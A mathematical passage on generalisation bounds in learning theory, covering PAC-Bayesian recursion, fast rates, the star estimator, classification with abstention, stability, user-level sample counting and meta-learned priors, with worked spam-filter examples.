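The experiments used neural networks trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same number of images of clothing. For T = 8, the parts grew from 469 images to 30,000, so every step could be evaluated on at least half the sample. The competing methods with informed priors split the sample in half. The table shows averages over five runs.

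| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion test error | Fashion bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Informed prior | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Informed prior and excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, T = 2 | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, T = 4 | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, T = 8 | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

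Subtracting a reference made a large difference here, unlike in the experiments with linear classifiers. It reduced the MNIST bound from 0.408 to 0.192 with the same split of the data. The recursion improved on this only when it had enough steps. With T = 2, half of the loose bound on R(ρ₁) remained in the final bound. With T = 8, the bound on R(ρ₁) was 0.612 but contributed only 0.612/128, or about 0.005.

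The recursion does not produce a fast rate. With γ = 1/2, an image that both networks misclassify gives a difference of 1/2 instead of 0. If two networks make identical errors on 10% of images, the variance of the difference is a quarter of the variance of a single loss, whereas full subtraction would reduce it to zero. But full subtraction would carry the whole error of the previous bound into the next one. In the last step on MNIST, the observed value of the bracket was 0.050 and its bound was 0.074, although the KL divergence divided by the number of observations was only 0.0006.

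*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) applies the recursion to actor-critic reinforcement learning, where one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. It uses a small number of evaluation runs of a trained policy on simulated locomotion tasks. The procedure divides the runs into portions and uses the posterior from each as the prior for the next, which yields a certificate for the policy's performance on new runs.

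### Conditional bounds

A fixed prior can fail even for simple classes. In 2020 Livni and Moran described a class with finite VC dimension where, for every learning algorithm, there is a noise-free distribution on which either the KL divergence is arbitrarily large or the risk exceeds 1/4. Grünwald and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the prior depend on more data. They pair each of the n training observations with one from an imagined second sample, called a ghost sample. The prior may depend on all n pairs, but not on which member of each pair was in the training sample. For a class of VC dimension V and a suitable version of empirical risk minimisation, the KL divergence from such a prior is at most V·ln(2n).

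Their bound assumes the Bernstein condition instead of measuring a variance. It limits the difference R(ρ) − r(ρ) by the sum of three terms:

- The complexity term is of order (KL/n)^(1/(2−β)), up to a factor that depends on K and an added ln ln n, with the KL divergence averaged over ghost samples. This is the fast term.
- The comparator term is min(1, 2β)·(r(ρ) − r(θ*)). It is zero or negative for empirical risk minimisation, but for other posteriors it depends on the unknown θ*.
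- The fluctuation term is of order ln(1/δ)/√n and contains no KL divergence. It disappears if the bound is only required to hold on average over samples.

Any bound on the risk itself must include a term of the last kind, because even for a single fixed predictor, the empirical risk differs from the risk by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the predictor's loss.

In the proof, as in Futami and Fujisawa's, a fair coin decides which member of each pair the learner sees. The key inequality contains the squared excess loss only on the ghost observation. The predictor doesn't depend on that observation, so the Bernstein condition bounds the expected square by a term that can be absorbed into the excess risk. A similar inequality in Audibert's thesis also contains the squares on the training observations, which are hard to remove without choosing λ of order √n, and that choice gives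 a slow rate.

The theorem describes rates and is of little use for computing guarantees. With K = 1 and δ = 5%, its constants make the fluctuation term larger than 1 until n reaches about 270,000. The theorem holds for every exponent up to the true β, so an analyst who does not know β can always use β = 0. The comparator term then vanishes, but the complexity term shrinks only like √(KL/n).

### A computable bound on the excess risk

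The un-expected Bernstein inequality can also bound the excess risk relative to θ* itself, without knowledge of K, if the class has finitely many predictors. Apply it to every pair of predictors θ and θ′, with a uniform prior on θ′. This adds ln M to the complexity for M predictors. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ and every θ′ satisfy

R(ρ) − R(θ′) ≤ r(ρ) − r(θ′) + (a(η)/η)·u(ρ, θ′) + (D + ln M)/(ηn),

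where u(ρ, θ′) is the mean squared difference of their losses on the sample. One of the θ′ is the best predictor, so the largest right-hand side over all θ′ is an upper bound on the excess risk. The analyst may choose a different η for each θ′ from a grid of m values after adding ln m.

An analyst tests a thousand filters on 10,000 messages, sets δ = 5% and picks the filter with the fewest errors. A rival that makes 0.5 percentage points more errors and disagrees with the chosen filter on 2% of messages contributes 0.5 points to the bound. If no other rival contributes more, the excess risk is at most 0.5 points, compared with 4.5 from the slow relative bound. Under the Bernstein condition with β = 1, rivals with nearly the same risk also have nearly the same losses, and the rest make noticeably more errors. The bound is then of order K·(D + ln M)/n, even though the analyst doesn't need K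 to compute it.

For a fair coin, the constant predictions 0 and 1 disagree on every toss. With 10,000 tosses, the same calculation gives a bound of about 3.5 points minus the chosen prediction's lead on the sample, compared with 2.7 points for the slow bound. The measured bound has to be slow here because the lower bounds for nearly fair coins apply to every method.

The analyst learns which case applies only after collecting the data. Suppose the analyst must set the labelling budget in advance and wants to guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.5 points for the best of the thousand filters. If K is known to be at most 1.25, the fast bound 4KD/n guarantees this with about 9,900 labels. Without an assumption about K, the slow bound requires about 790,000. A bound that uses the measured variance may reach 0.5 points with 10,000 labels, but the analyst can't guarantee that before collecting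 them.

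## Changing the predictor to keep the fast rate

For some losses, an analyst can guarantee a fast rate before collecting any data, without the Bernstein condition, by returning a predictor from outside the class. The slow-rate lower bounds for near-ties apply to methods that pick a predictor from the class. For 0–1 loss and absolute loss, they also apply to methods that can return a predictor from outside it, but for squared loss they do not.

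A predictor drawn at random from a posterior is still in the class. R(ρ) is an average of risks within the class, so it cannot fall below R(θ*). Averaging the predictions instead can give a risk lower than R(θ*).

### The average of two predictors

For squared loss, the average of two functions f and g satisfies

(Y − (f + g)/2)² = ½(Y − f)² + ½(Y − g)² − ¼(f − g)².

Taking expectations and writing u for E[(f − g)²], we get

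R((f + g)/2) = ½(R(f) + R(g)) − u/4.

In the earlier example of a coin that shows 1 with probability 50.5%, the constant predictor 1 has a risk of 0.495 and the constant 0 has a risk of 0.505, and 10,000 tosses are not enough to tell reliably which risk is lower. The average of the two predictors, the constant 1/2, has a risk of 0.25, and choosing it requires no data.

When the two functions differ less, averaging them reduces the risk by less, but comparing them is also less noisy. Suppose the two spam filters that disagree on 2% of messages output 0 or 1, and we measure their errors by squared loss. Their average outputs 1/2 on those messages, for a loss of 1/4 on each, so its risk is 19.5% instead of 20%. This gain of 0.5 percentage points is larger than the standard error of the difference between the filters' error rates on 10,000 messages, which is 0.14 points.

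The same trade-off gives a fast rate in general. If predictions and outcomes lie in [0,1], the mean squared difference between the losses of f and g is at most 4u. A sample of size n can therefore fail to reveal a difference in risk of up to about 2√(uC/n), where C depends on the confidence level. The excess risk of the average, relative to the better of the two functions, is then at most

√(uC/n) − u/4 ≤ C/n,

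whatever the value of u. In the fast derivation, the excess risk absorbed the variance, which required the Bernstein condition. Here the term −u/4 absorbs it, and this term comes from the curvature of the loss.

Leaving the class helps only if some weighted average of its members has a lower risk than θ*. The derivation of K = 4 for squared loss on a convex class used convexity only to ensure that no step from θ* towards another member lowers the risk. If no such step lowers the risk in a non-convex class, K = 4 there too, and empirical risk minimisation already achieves the fast rate. Van Erven and colleagues prove a similar result for other losses. If no weighted average has a lower risk than θ*, their condition for fast sequential prediction implies the central condition, so leaving the class brings no inherent improvement in the rate.

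### Progressive mixtures

With more than two functions, the analyst has to decide how to weight them. Exponential weighting uses the Gibbs posterior for this and predicts with the posterior mean. The progressive mixture averages such predictions over the course of the sample. As in SafeBayes, let ρ_i be the Gibbs posterior based on the first i observations with learning rate η, so that ρ_0 is the prior. The progressive mixture predicts

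f̂(x) = (1/(n + 1))·Σ E_{f∼ρ_i}[f(x)], with i running from 0 to n.

For M functions and a uniform prior, its risk satisfies, on average over samples,

E[R(f̂)] ≤ R(θ*) + (ln M)/(η(n + 1)).

The bound requires exp(−η·loss) to be a concave function of the prediction. For squared loss with predictions and outcomes in [0,1], this holds for η up to 1/2. With a thousand functions and 10,000 observations, the average excess risk is then at most 0.14 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points from the slow bound on the average.

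The proof, whose idea Audibert traces to Andrew Barron, does not use a variance. By concavity and Jensen's inequality, the loss of the posterior mean on observation i + 1 is at most −(1/η)·ln E_{ρ_i}[exp(−η·loss)]. This equals (ln W_i − ln W_{i+1})/η, where W_i is the prior average of exp(−η × total loss on the first i observations). In the sum over the n observations and one imagined extra, every term cancels except −(ln W_{n+1})/η. Since θ* has prior weight 1/M, this is at most the total loss of θ* plus (ln M)/η. Averaging over samples and dividing by n + 1 gives the bound, because for a convex loss the risk of an average prediction is at most the average of the risks.

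The concavity requirement replaces the Bernstein condition. It depends only on the loss, so the analyst can check it without knowing the data distribution.

Audibert also gives a sequential algorithm that works for losses without this property. At each step it draws a predictor, then adds a penalty to the loss of every other predictor. The penalty is η/2 times the squared difference between that predictor's loss and the loss of the one drawn. The bound holds for any loss, but it contains the average penalty. For 0–1 loss, this average is η/2 times the disagreement between predictors, so the bound again contains a variance term.

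### Why a fast average can hide slow samples

The bound on the progressive mixture's average excess risk does not carry over to a bound that holds with high probability. *Progressive Mixture Rules Are Deviation Suboptimal* (Audibert, 2007) proves that, for some classes, any high-probability bound on this excess risk shrinks no faster than 1/√n.

The coin shows how this can happen. With the constants 0 and 1 and squared loss, the posterior after i tosses depends only on how far ones are ahead of zeros, and it soon puts nearly all its weight on the constant that is ahead. The mixture's prediction q is therefore close to the share of the time that ones were in the lead. If the coin shows 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, the excess risk relative to the constant 1 is

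(2ε − q)·(1 − q).

For most samples this is far below zero. For example, it is −0.21 when ε = 0.005 and q = 0.7. But a random walk can easily spend almost all its time on one side. In roughly 1% of samples of 10,000 tosses, ones lead so rarely that q is below ε, and the excess risk is about half a percentage point or more. If ε shrinks like 1/√n, so does this excess risk, but the probability of such a sample shrinks only like n^(−1/4). At that probability, a fast bound with a term ln(1/δ)/n would allow an excess risk of only order (ln n)/n.

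*Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius, 2022) points out that a small average excess risk does not guarantee a small excess risk with high probability when the predictor can lie outside the class. Markov's inequality applies only to quantities that cannot be negative, and the excess risk of a predictor outside the class can be negative. The paper cites two methods for linear regression whose average excess risk has the best possible order, but whose excess risk exceeds a fixed constant with a probability that does not shrink as n grows.

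### The star estimator

Audibert's remedy is the star estimator, which has two steps:

1. Find the function ĝ in the class with the lowest empirical risk.
2. For every f in the class, consider all weighted averages of ĝ and f, and return the one with the lowest empirical risk overall.

The segments from ĝ to the other functions form a star. Suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz and μ-strongly convex in the prediction. Kanade and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the star estimator satisfies

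R(f̂) − R(θ*) ≤ constant × (L²/μ)·ln(M/δ)/n.

For a convex class, the Bernstein constant of such a loss is K = 2L²/μ, so this bound has the same order as the fast bound 4KD/n. The class here is instead a finite list of functions, which can contain near-ties. The star estimator also needs neither λ nor any other tuning parameter.

An analyst could instead minimise the empirical risk over all weighted averages of the M functions. That set is convex, so it satisfies the Bernstein condition, but it can have M − 1 dimensions and a complexity far greater than ln M. The star estimator mixes only two functions at a time, which keeps the complexity at order ln M.

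The benefit of changing the predictor depends on the curvature of the loss. In *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*, Lecué (2007) studies a continuous range of losses with different degrees of convexity and finds that the best rate for competing with M classifiers is either √((ln M)/n) or (ln M)/n. When the loss is somewhat more than convex, empirical risk minimisation over M binary classifiers does not achieve the best rate, with or without a penalty, even under the margin condition, which does not guarantee that the class contains the Bayes classifier.

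### The offset argument

Let Q be the average of (f̂(x) − θ*(x))² over the sample, where θ*(x) is the comparator's prediction. The star estimator satisfies, on every sample,

r(f̂) ≤ r(θ*) − c·Q,

with c = 1/18 for squared loss, as Tengyuan Liang, Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan showed in 2015. The star estimator therefore fits the sample better than θ* by an amount that grows with its distance from θ*. One reason is that the search in the second step includes the midpoint between ĝ and θ*. By the identity for averages, the empirical risk of this midpoint is below r(θ*) by at least a quarter of the mean squared distance between ĝ and θ* on the sample. A geometric argument then replaces ĝ with f̂ at the cost of a smaller factor.

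The better fit pays for the sampling noise. The excess risk is the sum of r(f̂) − r(θ*) and a noise term, which is of order L√(QC/n) if C now measures the complexity of the possible outputs. Hence

R(f̂) − R(θ*) ≤ L√(QC/n) − c·Q ≤ L²C/(4cn).

This is only a sketch, because f̂ depends on the sample and the noise must be controlled for all possible outputs at once. Liang and his co-authors did this for the average excess risk. Kanade and colleagues prove a version that holds with high probability. They require only the offset condition, which is the inequality r(f̂) ≤ r(θ*) − c·Q + ε(δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε(δ) is a small allowance. If predictions and outcomes lie between −b and b and L′ = L + cb, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

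R(f̂) − R(θ*) ≤ constant × [L′·𝓡 + L′²·ln(1/δ)/(cn)] + ε(δ).

The quantity 𝓡 is the offset Rademacher complexity of the possible differences h between f̂ and θ*, including scaled-down copies of them. To define it, attach an independent random sign σ_i to each observation. Then 𝓡 is the expected value of the maximum over h of

(1/n)·Σ [σ_i·h(x_i) − a·h(x_i)²] − a·E[h(x)²], with a = c/L′.

The first term is larger for functions that can match random signs, and the two squared terms penalize large differences. For combinations of k out of M functions, 𝓡 is at most a constant times k·ln(eM/k)/(an). The star estimator combines two functions and the comparator adds a third, so k = 3 and 𝓡 is of order (ln M)/n for a fixed loss.

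The main technical step is a concentration inequality for the maximum inside 𝓡. Because of the negative squared terms, the variance of this maximum is at most a multiple of its mean. The classical proof uses Talagrand's inequality, which doesn't give this relation, so the proof has to assume the Bernstein condition.

The offset condition is the sample analogue of the Bernstein condition. Suppose that E[X] ≥ c·E[(f − θ*)²] for every distribution of the data, as for squared loss on a convex class. The inequality then holds for the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each observation and makes the empirical risk minimiser the comparator. This gives the offset condition for empirical risk minimisation with the same c. The argument doesn't cover classification with low label noise, where the Bernstein condition holds only for some distributions.

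The condition also covers methods that do not minimise over the star. The midpoint estimator first discards every function whose empirical risk is clearly above that of ĝ, then chooses the best midpoint between ĝ and a remaining function. It has the same rate as the star estimator, but its threshold contains δ and a constant that the analyst must set. For linear predictors trained by gradient descent in continuous time, Kanade and colleagues show that some stopping time satisfies the condition with c = μ/2. That stopping time depends on θ*, so the analyst needs another way to choose when to stop.

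All these methods replace the Bernstein condition with a curved loss and a particular way of constructing the predictor. The guarantee applies to the constructed predictor, which may combine two models, in which case both must be kept to make predictions.

### Abstaining under 0–1 loss

A spam filter has to return a label, so it cannot output 1/2 where two rules disagree. Tossing a coin on those messages gives a risk halfway between the two risks, with nothing subtracted. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, recover the missing term by letting the classifier abstain at a cost of 1/2 − p, slightly less than the risk of a coin toss. The risk becomes

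R_p(f) = P(f gives a wrong label) + (1/2 − p)·P(f abstains).

Take two filters f and g that disagree on a share u of messages, and consider the rule that follows them where they agree and abstains elsewhere. Its risk is

½(R(f) + R(g)) − p·u.

With the two filters from before and p = 0.1, this is 19.8%. The squared-loss example corresponds to p = 1/4, because a prediction of 1/2 then costs 1/4. A sample can miss a difference in risk of about √(uC/n) between the filters, so the excess risk of the abstaining rule is at most

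½√(uC/n) − p·u ≤ C/(16pn).

The full algorithm uses 2n observations and works for any class of finite VC dimension V:

1. On the first half, find the classifier ĝ with the fewest errors, and keep every classifier f whose empirical risk exceeds that of ĝ by at most a constant times α² + α√u. Here u is the observed disagreement between f and ĝ, and α² = (V·ln(n/V) + ln(1/δ))/n.
2. For each f that remains, form the rule that abstains where f and ĝ disagree.
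3. On the second half, choose the rule with the lowest empirical version of R_p, using p = 1/4 if p is larger than that.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting rule satisfies

R_p(f̂) − R(θ*) ≤ constant × (V·ln(n/V) + ln(1/δ))/(np).

The theorem makes no assumption about label noise and does not require the Bayes classifier to be in the class. In the proof, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy code an abstention as 1/2 and use the loss |f − Y|^q, where 2^(−q) = 1/2 − p. This loss has curvature of order q − 1, which goes to zero as p does.

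The parameter p plays the same role as the margin h in the bounds of Massart and Nédélec, so 1/p takes the place of K. Any p above zero gives a rate of 1/n up to a logarithm, but when p is small, the abstention bound is useful only for very large samples. If V = 10 and we ignore constants and the ln(1/δ) term, then with 10,000 observations the abstention bound is 0.028 for p = 1/4 and 0.69 for p = 0.01, while the slow bound with the same logarithm is 0.083. For p = 0.01, the abstention bound is smaller than the slow bound only above about 1.2 million observations.

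This approach needs someone to handle the abstentions at the stated cost, such as a reviewer who does slightly better than guessing. The comparator θ* must still label every message. If no reviewer is available, the analyst can replace each abstention with a coin toss and still get the slow rate of empirical risk minimisation, up to a logarithmic factor. If the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1, the coin-toss version also achieves the fast rate, and the share of abstentions is at most a constant times K²·(V·ln(n/V) + ln(1/δ))/n.

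The algorithm can do without abstentions if any two classifiers in the class disagree on at most m possible inputs and the margin is at least a known h > 0. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy run it with p = h/2 and label each input on which it would abstain by a majority vote among that input's labels in a third part of the sample. The excess risk is then at most a constant times (V·ln(n/V) + m + ln(1/δ))/(nh), even if the Bayes classifier is not in the class.

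If there is no such limit m, no algorithm can guarantee a fast rate for every input distribution, even when the labels contain no noise. The rules "mark everything" and "mark nothing" illustrate this because they disagree on every possible message, and a majority vote can't help with messages that never appear twice.

### Stability and growth on the sample

Another way to get a fast rate keeps the ordinary empirical risk minimiser and uses the fact that, for some losses, changing one observation barely moves it. Let γ again be the largest change in loss that uniform stability allows. For losses in [0,1], Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved that the difference between the risk and the empirical risk of a uniformly stable algorithm is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

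γ·ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

They also constructed a learning problem that attains this order. Stability alone therefore gives only a slow rate for this difference, even if γ is of order 1/n.

A fast bound on the excess risk needs a further assumption. One option is the generalised Bernstein condition, in which the comparator may depend on the predictor. The condition can use the variance of the excess loss in place of its mean square. For a uniformly stable empirical risk minimiser, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen then obtain

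R(θ̂) − R* ≤ 84γt + 2√(Kγt/n) + 4t/n, with t = ln(1/δ) + 2,

where R* is the lowest risk in the class. This is the bound that no longer contains the factor ln n from Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy's result. The constants are still large. When the sample mean estimates the mean of an outcome in [0,1] under squared loss, γ = 2/n and K = 4. With δ = 5% and 10,000 observations, the bound is 8.7 percentage points, while the true average excess risk is at most 0.0025 points.

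Their other result does without any Bernstein condition on the population. It requires the loss to be L-Lipschitz in the parameters and the empirical risk to grow quadratically away from its minimisers. In symbols, for every possible sample and every θ,

r(θ) − min r ≥ (μ/2)·(distance from θ to the nearest minimiser of r)²,

with the same μ > 0 throughout. With probability at least 1 − δ, every empirical risk minimiser θ̂ then satisfies

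R(θ̂) − R* ≤ 1310·(L²/μ)·(ln(1/δ) + 2)/n.

The minimiser doesn't have to be unique, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For strongly convex Lipschitz losses, the result settles whether a rate of 1/n holds without smoothness and with a factor of only ln(1/δ), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and co-authors left open in 2009.

The growth condition limits how far the minimisers can move when one observation is replaced. Let d be the distance from an old minimiser to the nearest new one. The replacement changes the difference in empirical risk between these two points by at most 2Ld/n. The old minimiser was at least as good as the new one on the old sample, so on the new sample it is worse by at most 2Ld/n. By the growth condition, it is worse by at least (μ/2)·d². So d ≤ 4L/(μn), and the old minimiser's empirical risk on the new sample is within 8L²/(μn²) of the minimum.

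Replacing one observation therefore changes the lowest empirical risk by almost the same amount whatever the other observations are. Replacing one of the others alters that amount by only order L²/(μn²). A new concentration inequality combines these pairwise interactions through the square root of their sum of squares, so the n² pairs together contribute order L²/(μn). Earlier proofs had an additional factor of ln n.

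This is consistent with the lower bounds for near-ties. If the class contains only the constants 0 and 1, and one outcome leads by a single toss, the two empirical risks differ by 1/n. The distance between the constants is 1, so μ can be at most 2/n, and the bound no longer shrinks as n grows.

The growth condition must hold with one μ for all samples, so observing it on the sample at hand is not enough. Strong convexity, for example from a ridge penalty, guarantees it. In unpenalised linear regression, the growth constant depends on how the sampled inputs vary, and no positive μ works for every sample. The factor 1310 also makes the result useful only for describing rates. In the example with the sample mean, the bound exceeds 1 until n reaches about 13,000.

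If an optimiser stops at an empirical risk e above the minimum, the bound increases by L√(2e/μ). For a standard subgradient method with T steps on a strongly convex loss, the increase is of order (L²/μ)/√T. Matching the statistical error therefore takes on the order of n² steps, or roughly 100 million for 10,000 observations.

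## Counting users instead of observations

Most of the bounds so far require n independent observations. Messages from the same user are rarely independent, because one person's contacts and habits affect all of them. An analyst who wants a guarantee for new users must therefore treat the users as the independent draws and replace n in the bounds with the number of users.

### Averaging within each user

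In the usual two-level model, an analyst draws N users independently from a population and then collects m messages from each user's own distribution. The risk R(θ) is now the expected loss on a random message from a random new user, and θ* has the lowest risk of any predictor in the class.

Let X̄ be the average of the excess loss X over one user's m messages. The N user averages are independent, lie between −1 and 1, and have mean R(θ) − R(θ*). The derivation of the slow bound uses only these properties, so the bound holds with N in place of n. For 1,000 users with 100 messages each and D = 10, its last two terms add up to √(2D/N) = 0.14 at the best λ. Treating all 100,000 messages as independent would give 0.014.

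The fast bound also needs a Bernstein condition for X̄. It follows from the condition for single messages, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares:

E[X̄²] ≤ E[X²] ≤ K·(E[X])^β = K·(E[X̄])^β.

The constant and the exponent stay the same no matter how strongly a user's messages depend on each other. With K = 1 and a posterior that does at least as well as θ* on the sample, the fast bound is 4KD/N = 0.04. If N counted messages instead of users, the bound would be 0.0004.

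Additional messages from the same users can still help. Let μ be a user's own mean excess loss. If the m messages are independent given the user, then

Var(X̄) = Var(μ) + (average variance within a user)/m.

Only the second part shrinks as m grows. For the two spam filters that disagree on 2% of messages, the excess loss has a variance of 0.02. If a tenth of this variance is between users, the variance of X̄ for m = 100 is 0.002 + 0.018/100 = 0.00218. The average over 1,000 users is then as precise as an average over about 9,200 independent messages. The table gives this number for other cases.

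| Share of the variance between users | 1,000 users, m = 100 | 1,000 users, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 91,000 |
| 10% | 9,200 | 9,900 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Averaging can also make the Bernstein constant smaller. When a user's messages are independent given the user,

E[X̄²] = E[X²]/m + (1 − 1/m)·E[μ²].

If θ* is the best predictor for every user, μ always lies between 0 and 1, so E[μ²] ≤ E[μ]. The user averages then satisfy the Bernstein condition with β = 1 and constant K/m + 1. With K = 20 and m = 100, the constant is 1.2, and the fast bound falls from 0.8 to 0.048. Label noise that is independent across messages mostly averages out within a user.

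The bound still shrinks only like 1/N, and no method can do better in general. Suppose θ is always wrong for one user in a thousand, θ* is always right for those users, and the two agree for everyone else. The excess risk of θ is then 0.1 percentage points. With probability 37%, a sample of 1,000 users includes none of the users for whom θ and θ* differ, regardless of how many messages each user contributes.

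The bounds with a measured variance apply to users in the same way. In the un-expected Bernstein bound, V becomes the mean square of the user averages. For the two filters with V = 0.00218, N = 1,000 and D = 10, the last two terms add 2.4 percentage points, while the slow bound adds 14. The 2.4 points include the correction for choosing η from a grid of five values, but almost all of them come from the complexity term.

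When users contribute different numbers of messages, the analyst has to decide how to define the risk. Averaging within each user first gives the risk for an average user, while pooling all messages gives the risk for an average message. If a tenth of users send 1,000 messages each with a 30% error rate, and the rest send 10 each with a 10% error rate, the risk is 12% for an average user and 28% for an average message. The bounds above apply to the risk for an average user. The user averages remain independent and identically distributed if each user's number of messages is drawn along with the user's other characteristics.

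### When users disagree

A shared predictor runs into trouble when users want different things. Suppose 51% of users count a newsletter as spam, 49% don't, and nobody ever changes their mind. The class contains only the rules "mark it" and "don't mark it". The comparator is "mark it", and the excess loss of the other rule is +1 for every message from the first group of users and −1 for every message from the second. Hence

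E[X̄] = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, E[X̄²] = 1 and K = 50.

This is the nearly fair coin again, with one toss per user. With N = 1,000 and D = 10, the fast bound is 2, which guarantees nothing. In about 26% of samples of this size, the majority prefers the wrong rule. Reducing this to 5% takes about 6,800 users, and asking each user about the newsletter a hundred times does not lower that number. If the 100,000 answers from 1,000 users were independent, a lead of 0.02 would be more than six standard errors.

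An analyst needs at least two answers from some of the users to detect the problem, because a single answer can have the same distribution with or without it. Suppose instead that every user is undecided and marks the newsletter as spam 51% of the time, independently on each occasion. A single answer has the same distribution as before, with K = 50. But for m = 100 the mean square of X̄ is 0.0104, so the user averages satisfy the condition with K = 0.52, and the fast bound is 0.021.

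In the first case, the better rule is wrong for 49% of users even with unlimited data. A relative bound does not show this error, because the comparator makes it too. If the filter can adapt to each user, one answer is enough to learn that user's preference. The theory for this setting gives each user a separate posterior and uses data from the other users to choose the prior.

### Other meanings of "user-level"

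Several PAC-Bayesian papers on personalisation refer to users or clients, but their bounds do not all count them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, use the phrase "user-level personalization" for adapting a language model to one person. Their prior is centred on weights learned from other conversations. For m interactions with one user in a new domain, they apply the bound

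R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln((m + 1)/δ))/(2m)).

The interactions are the independent draws, so the guarantee covers that user's future interactions in that domain. With ten interactions and δ = 5%, the square root is at least 0.52, even if the weights do not move. Wang and colleagues use the bound mainly to justify a penalty of order 1/m on changes to the weights. Their system uses the posterior mean instead of random draws from the posterior.

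Boroujeni, Krause and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Personalized Federated Learning of Probabilistic Models*, call a similar result a "client-level" bound. They draw the clients from a population, but this bound concerns one client's risk and counts that client's observations. It also allows the client's own data to influence the prior. The method that produces the prior must be ε-differentially private, which means that replacing one of the client's observations changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The bound is then the basic one with

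mε²/2 + ε·√(m·ln(4/δ)/2) + ln 2

added to D. For m = 100 and δ = 5%, this is 2.7 if ε = 0.1 and 65 if ε = 1. New clients, whose data played no part in the prior, have a separate bound.

Mguni, Ma and Wang come closer to two-level sampling in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (2026). They define "User risk" over tasks that a person might describe to a language model, and their PAC-Bayesian bounds tighten as both the number of tasks and the number of samples per task grow. They also prove that some risk remains when a prompt cannot convey the whole task. A relative bound subtracts any part of this risk that the comparator shares.

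User-level privacy is a different guarantee, which limits what an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person. Jain, Rush and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Model Personalization*, describe it as control over what leaks about a user's entire data set. The formal definition replaces all of a user's observations at once instead of a single one. A filter with a small excess risk may still reveal someone's messages, and an algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly private even though its excess risk may be large. Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, seek a small excess risk under user-level privacy when the users' best parameters differ but share a low-dimensional structure.

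Papers on privacy also count users without allowing their distributions to differ. In *Improved Bounds for Pure Private Agnostic Learning* (2024), each user holds m independent draws from the same distribution. The user-level error of a classifier is the probability that it makes more than t errors on a user's m observations. A difference α in the error rate can become a difference of order √m·α in the user-level error. For example, with m = 100 and t = 20, increasing the error rate from 20% to 21% increases the user-level error from about 44% to 54%. This magnification disappears if the errors come from a few users for whom the classifier always fails.

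### Learning a prior from earlier users

With a separate posterior for each user, a good prior matters because only m observations offset the KL divergence in each user's bound. The localised priors described earlier need no extra users but appear only in proofs. In meta-learning, the analyst learns an actual prior from N earlier users, or "tasks", and applies it to new ones. *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) proves that a Bernstein condition always holds for learning the prior, even if it fails for every user's own data.

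Let r_i be the empirical risk on user i's data. Riou and colleagues score a prior π on this user by the lowest value that the Gibbs posterior achieves:

J_i(π) = min over ρ of [r_i(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ] = −(1/λ)·ln E_π[exp(−λr_i)].

For losses in [0,1], J_i also lies in [0,1]. Let π* be the prior with the lowest expected score among all distributions over predictors. Then every prior π satisfies

E[(J_i(π) − J_i(π*))²] ≤ 8e·E[J_i(π) − J_i(π*)],

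where the expectation is over both users and their data. The constant 8e is about 21.7, and for losses in [0,C] it is 8eC.

The reason is the same as for squared loss on a convex class. Mixing two priors in equal parts averages their values of w = E_π[exp(−λr_i)]. The score, −(1/λ)·ln w, is strictly convex in w, so the mixture's score is lower than the average of the two scores unless they are equal. Since π* is the best of all priors, its expected score is no higher than that of the mixture of π and π*. The expected score of π must then exceed that of π* by an amount that grows with the squared difference between their scores.

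A change of variable keeps λ out of the constant. Let x = w^(1/(2λ)) for the prior π, and let y be the same quantity for π*. Both lie between e^(−1/2) and 1, and the score equals −2·ln x. On this interval, the slope of −2·ln x is at most 2√e in absolute value and its second derivative is at least 2. So

(J_i(π) − J_i(π*))² ≤ 4e·(x − y)²,

while the mixture's score is below the average of the two scores by at least (x − y)²/4. The squared difference is therefore at most 16e times this gain from mixing. On average, the gain is at most half of the expected difference in score, because otherwise the mixture would be better than π*. This gives 8e. The argument also requires λ ≥ 1/2, which the preprint does not state but which any useful λ satisfies.

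The newsletter example shows why near-ties between priors do no harm here. A prior with all its mass on "mark it" has an expected score of 0.49, and one with all its mass on "don't mark it" has 0.51. Although these expected scores are close, the two priors' scores differ by 1 on every user. With λ = 50, the equal mixture scores about (ln 2)/50 = 0.014 on every user, so neither of the original priors is close to optimal. Starting from the mixture with m = 100, the Gibbs posterior has an average risk of at most 0.028 by Alquier's theorem, because each user's best rule makes no errors and K = 1.

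### What the upper-level result guarantees

To learn the prior, Riou and colleagues apply the Gibbs construction a second time. They fix a distribution over candidate priors and reweight it according to the priors' average scores on the N users. Suppose there are M candidates with equal initial weight, and that every user's data satisfy a Bernstein condition with β = 1 and the same K. With λ = m/(K + 1), the average excess risk on a new user, relative to that user's own best predictor, is at most

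4G + 4·(1 + 8e)·(ln M)/N.

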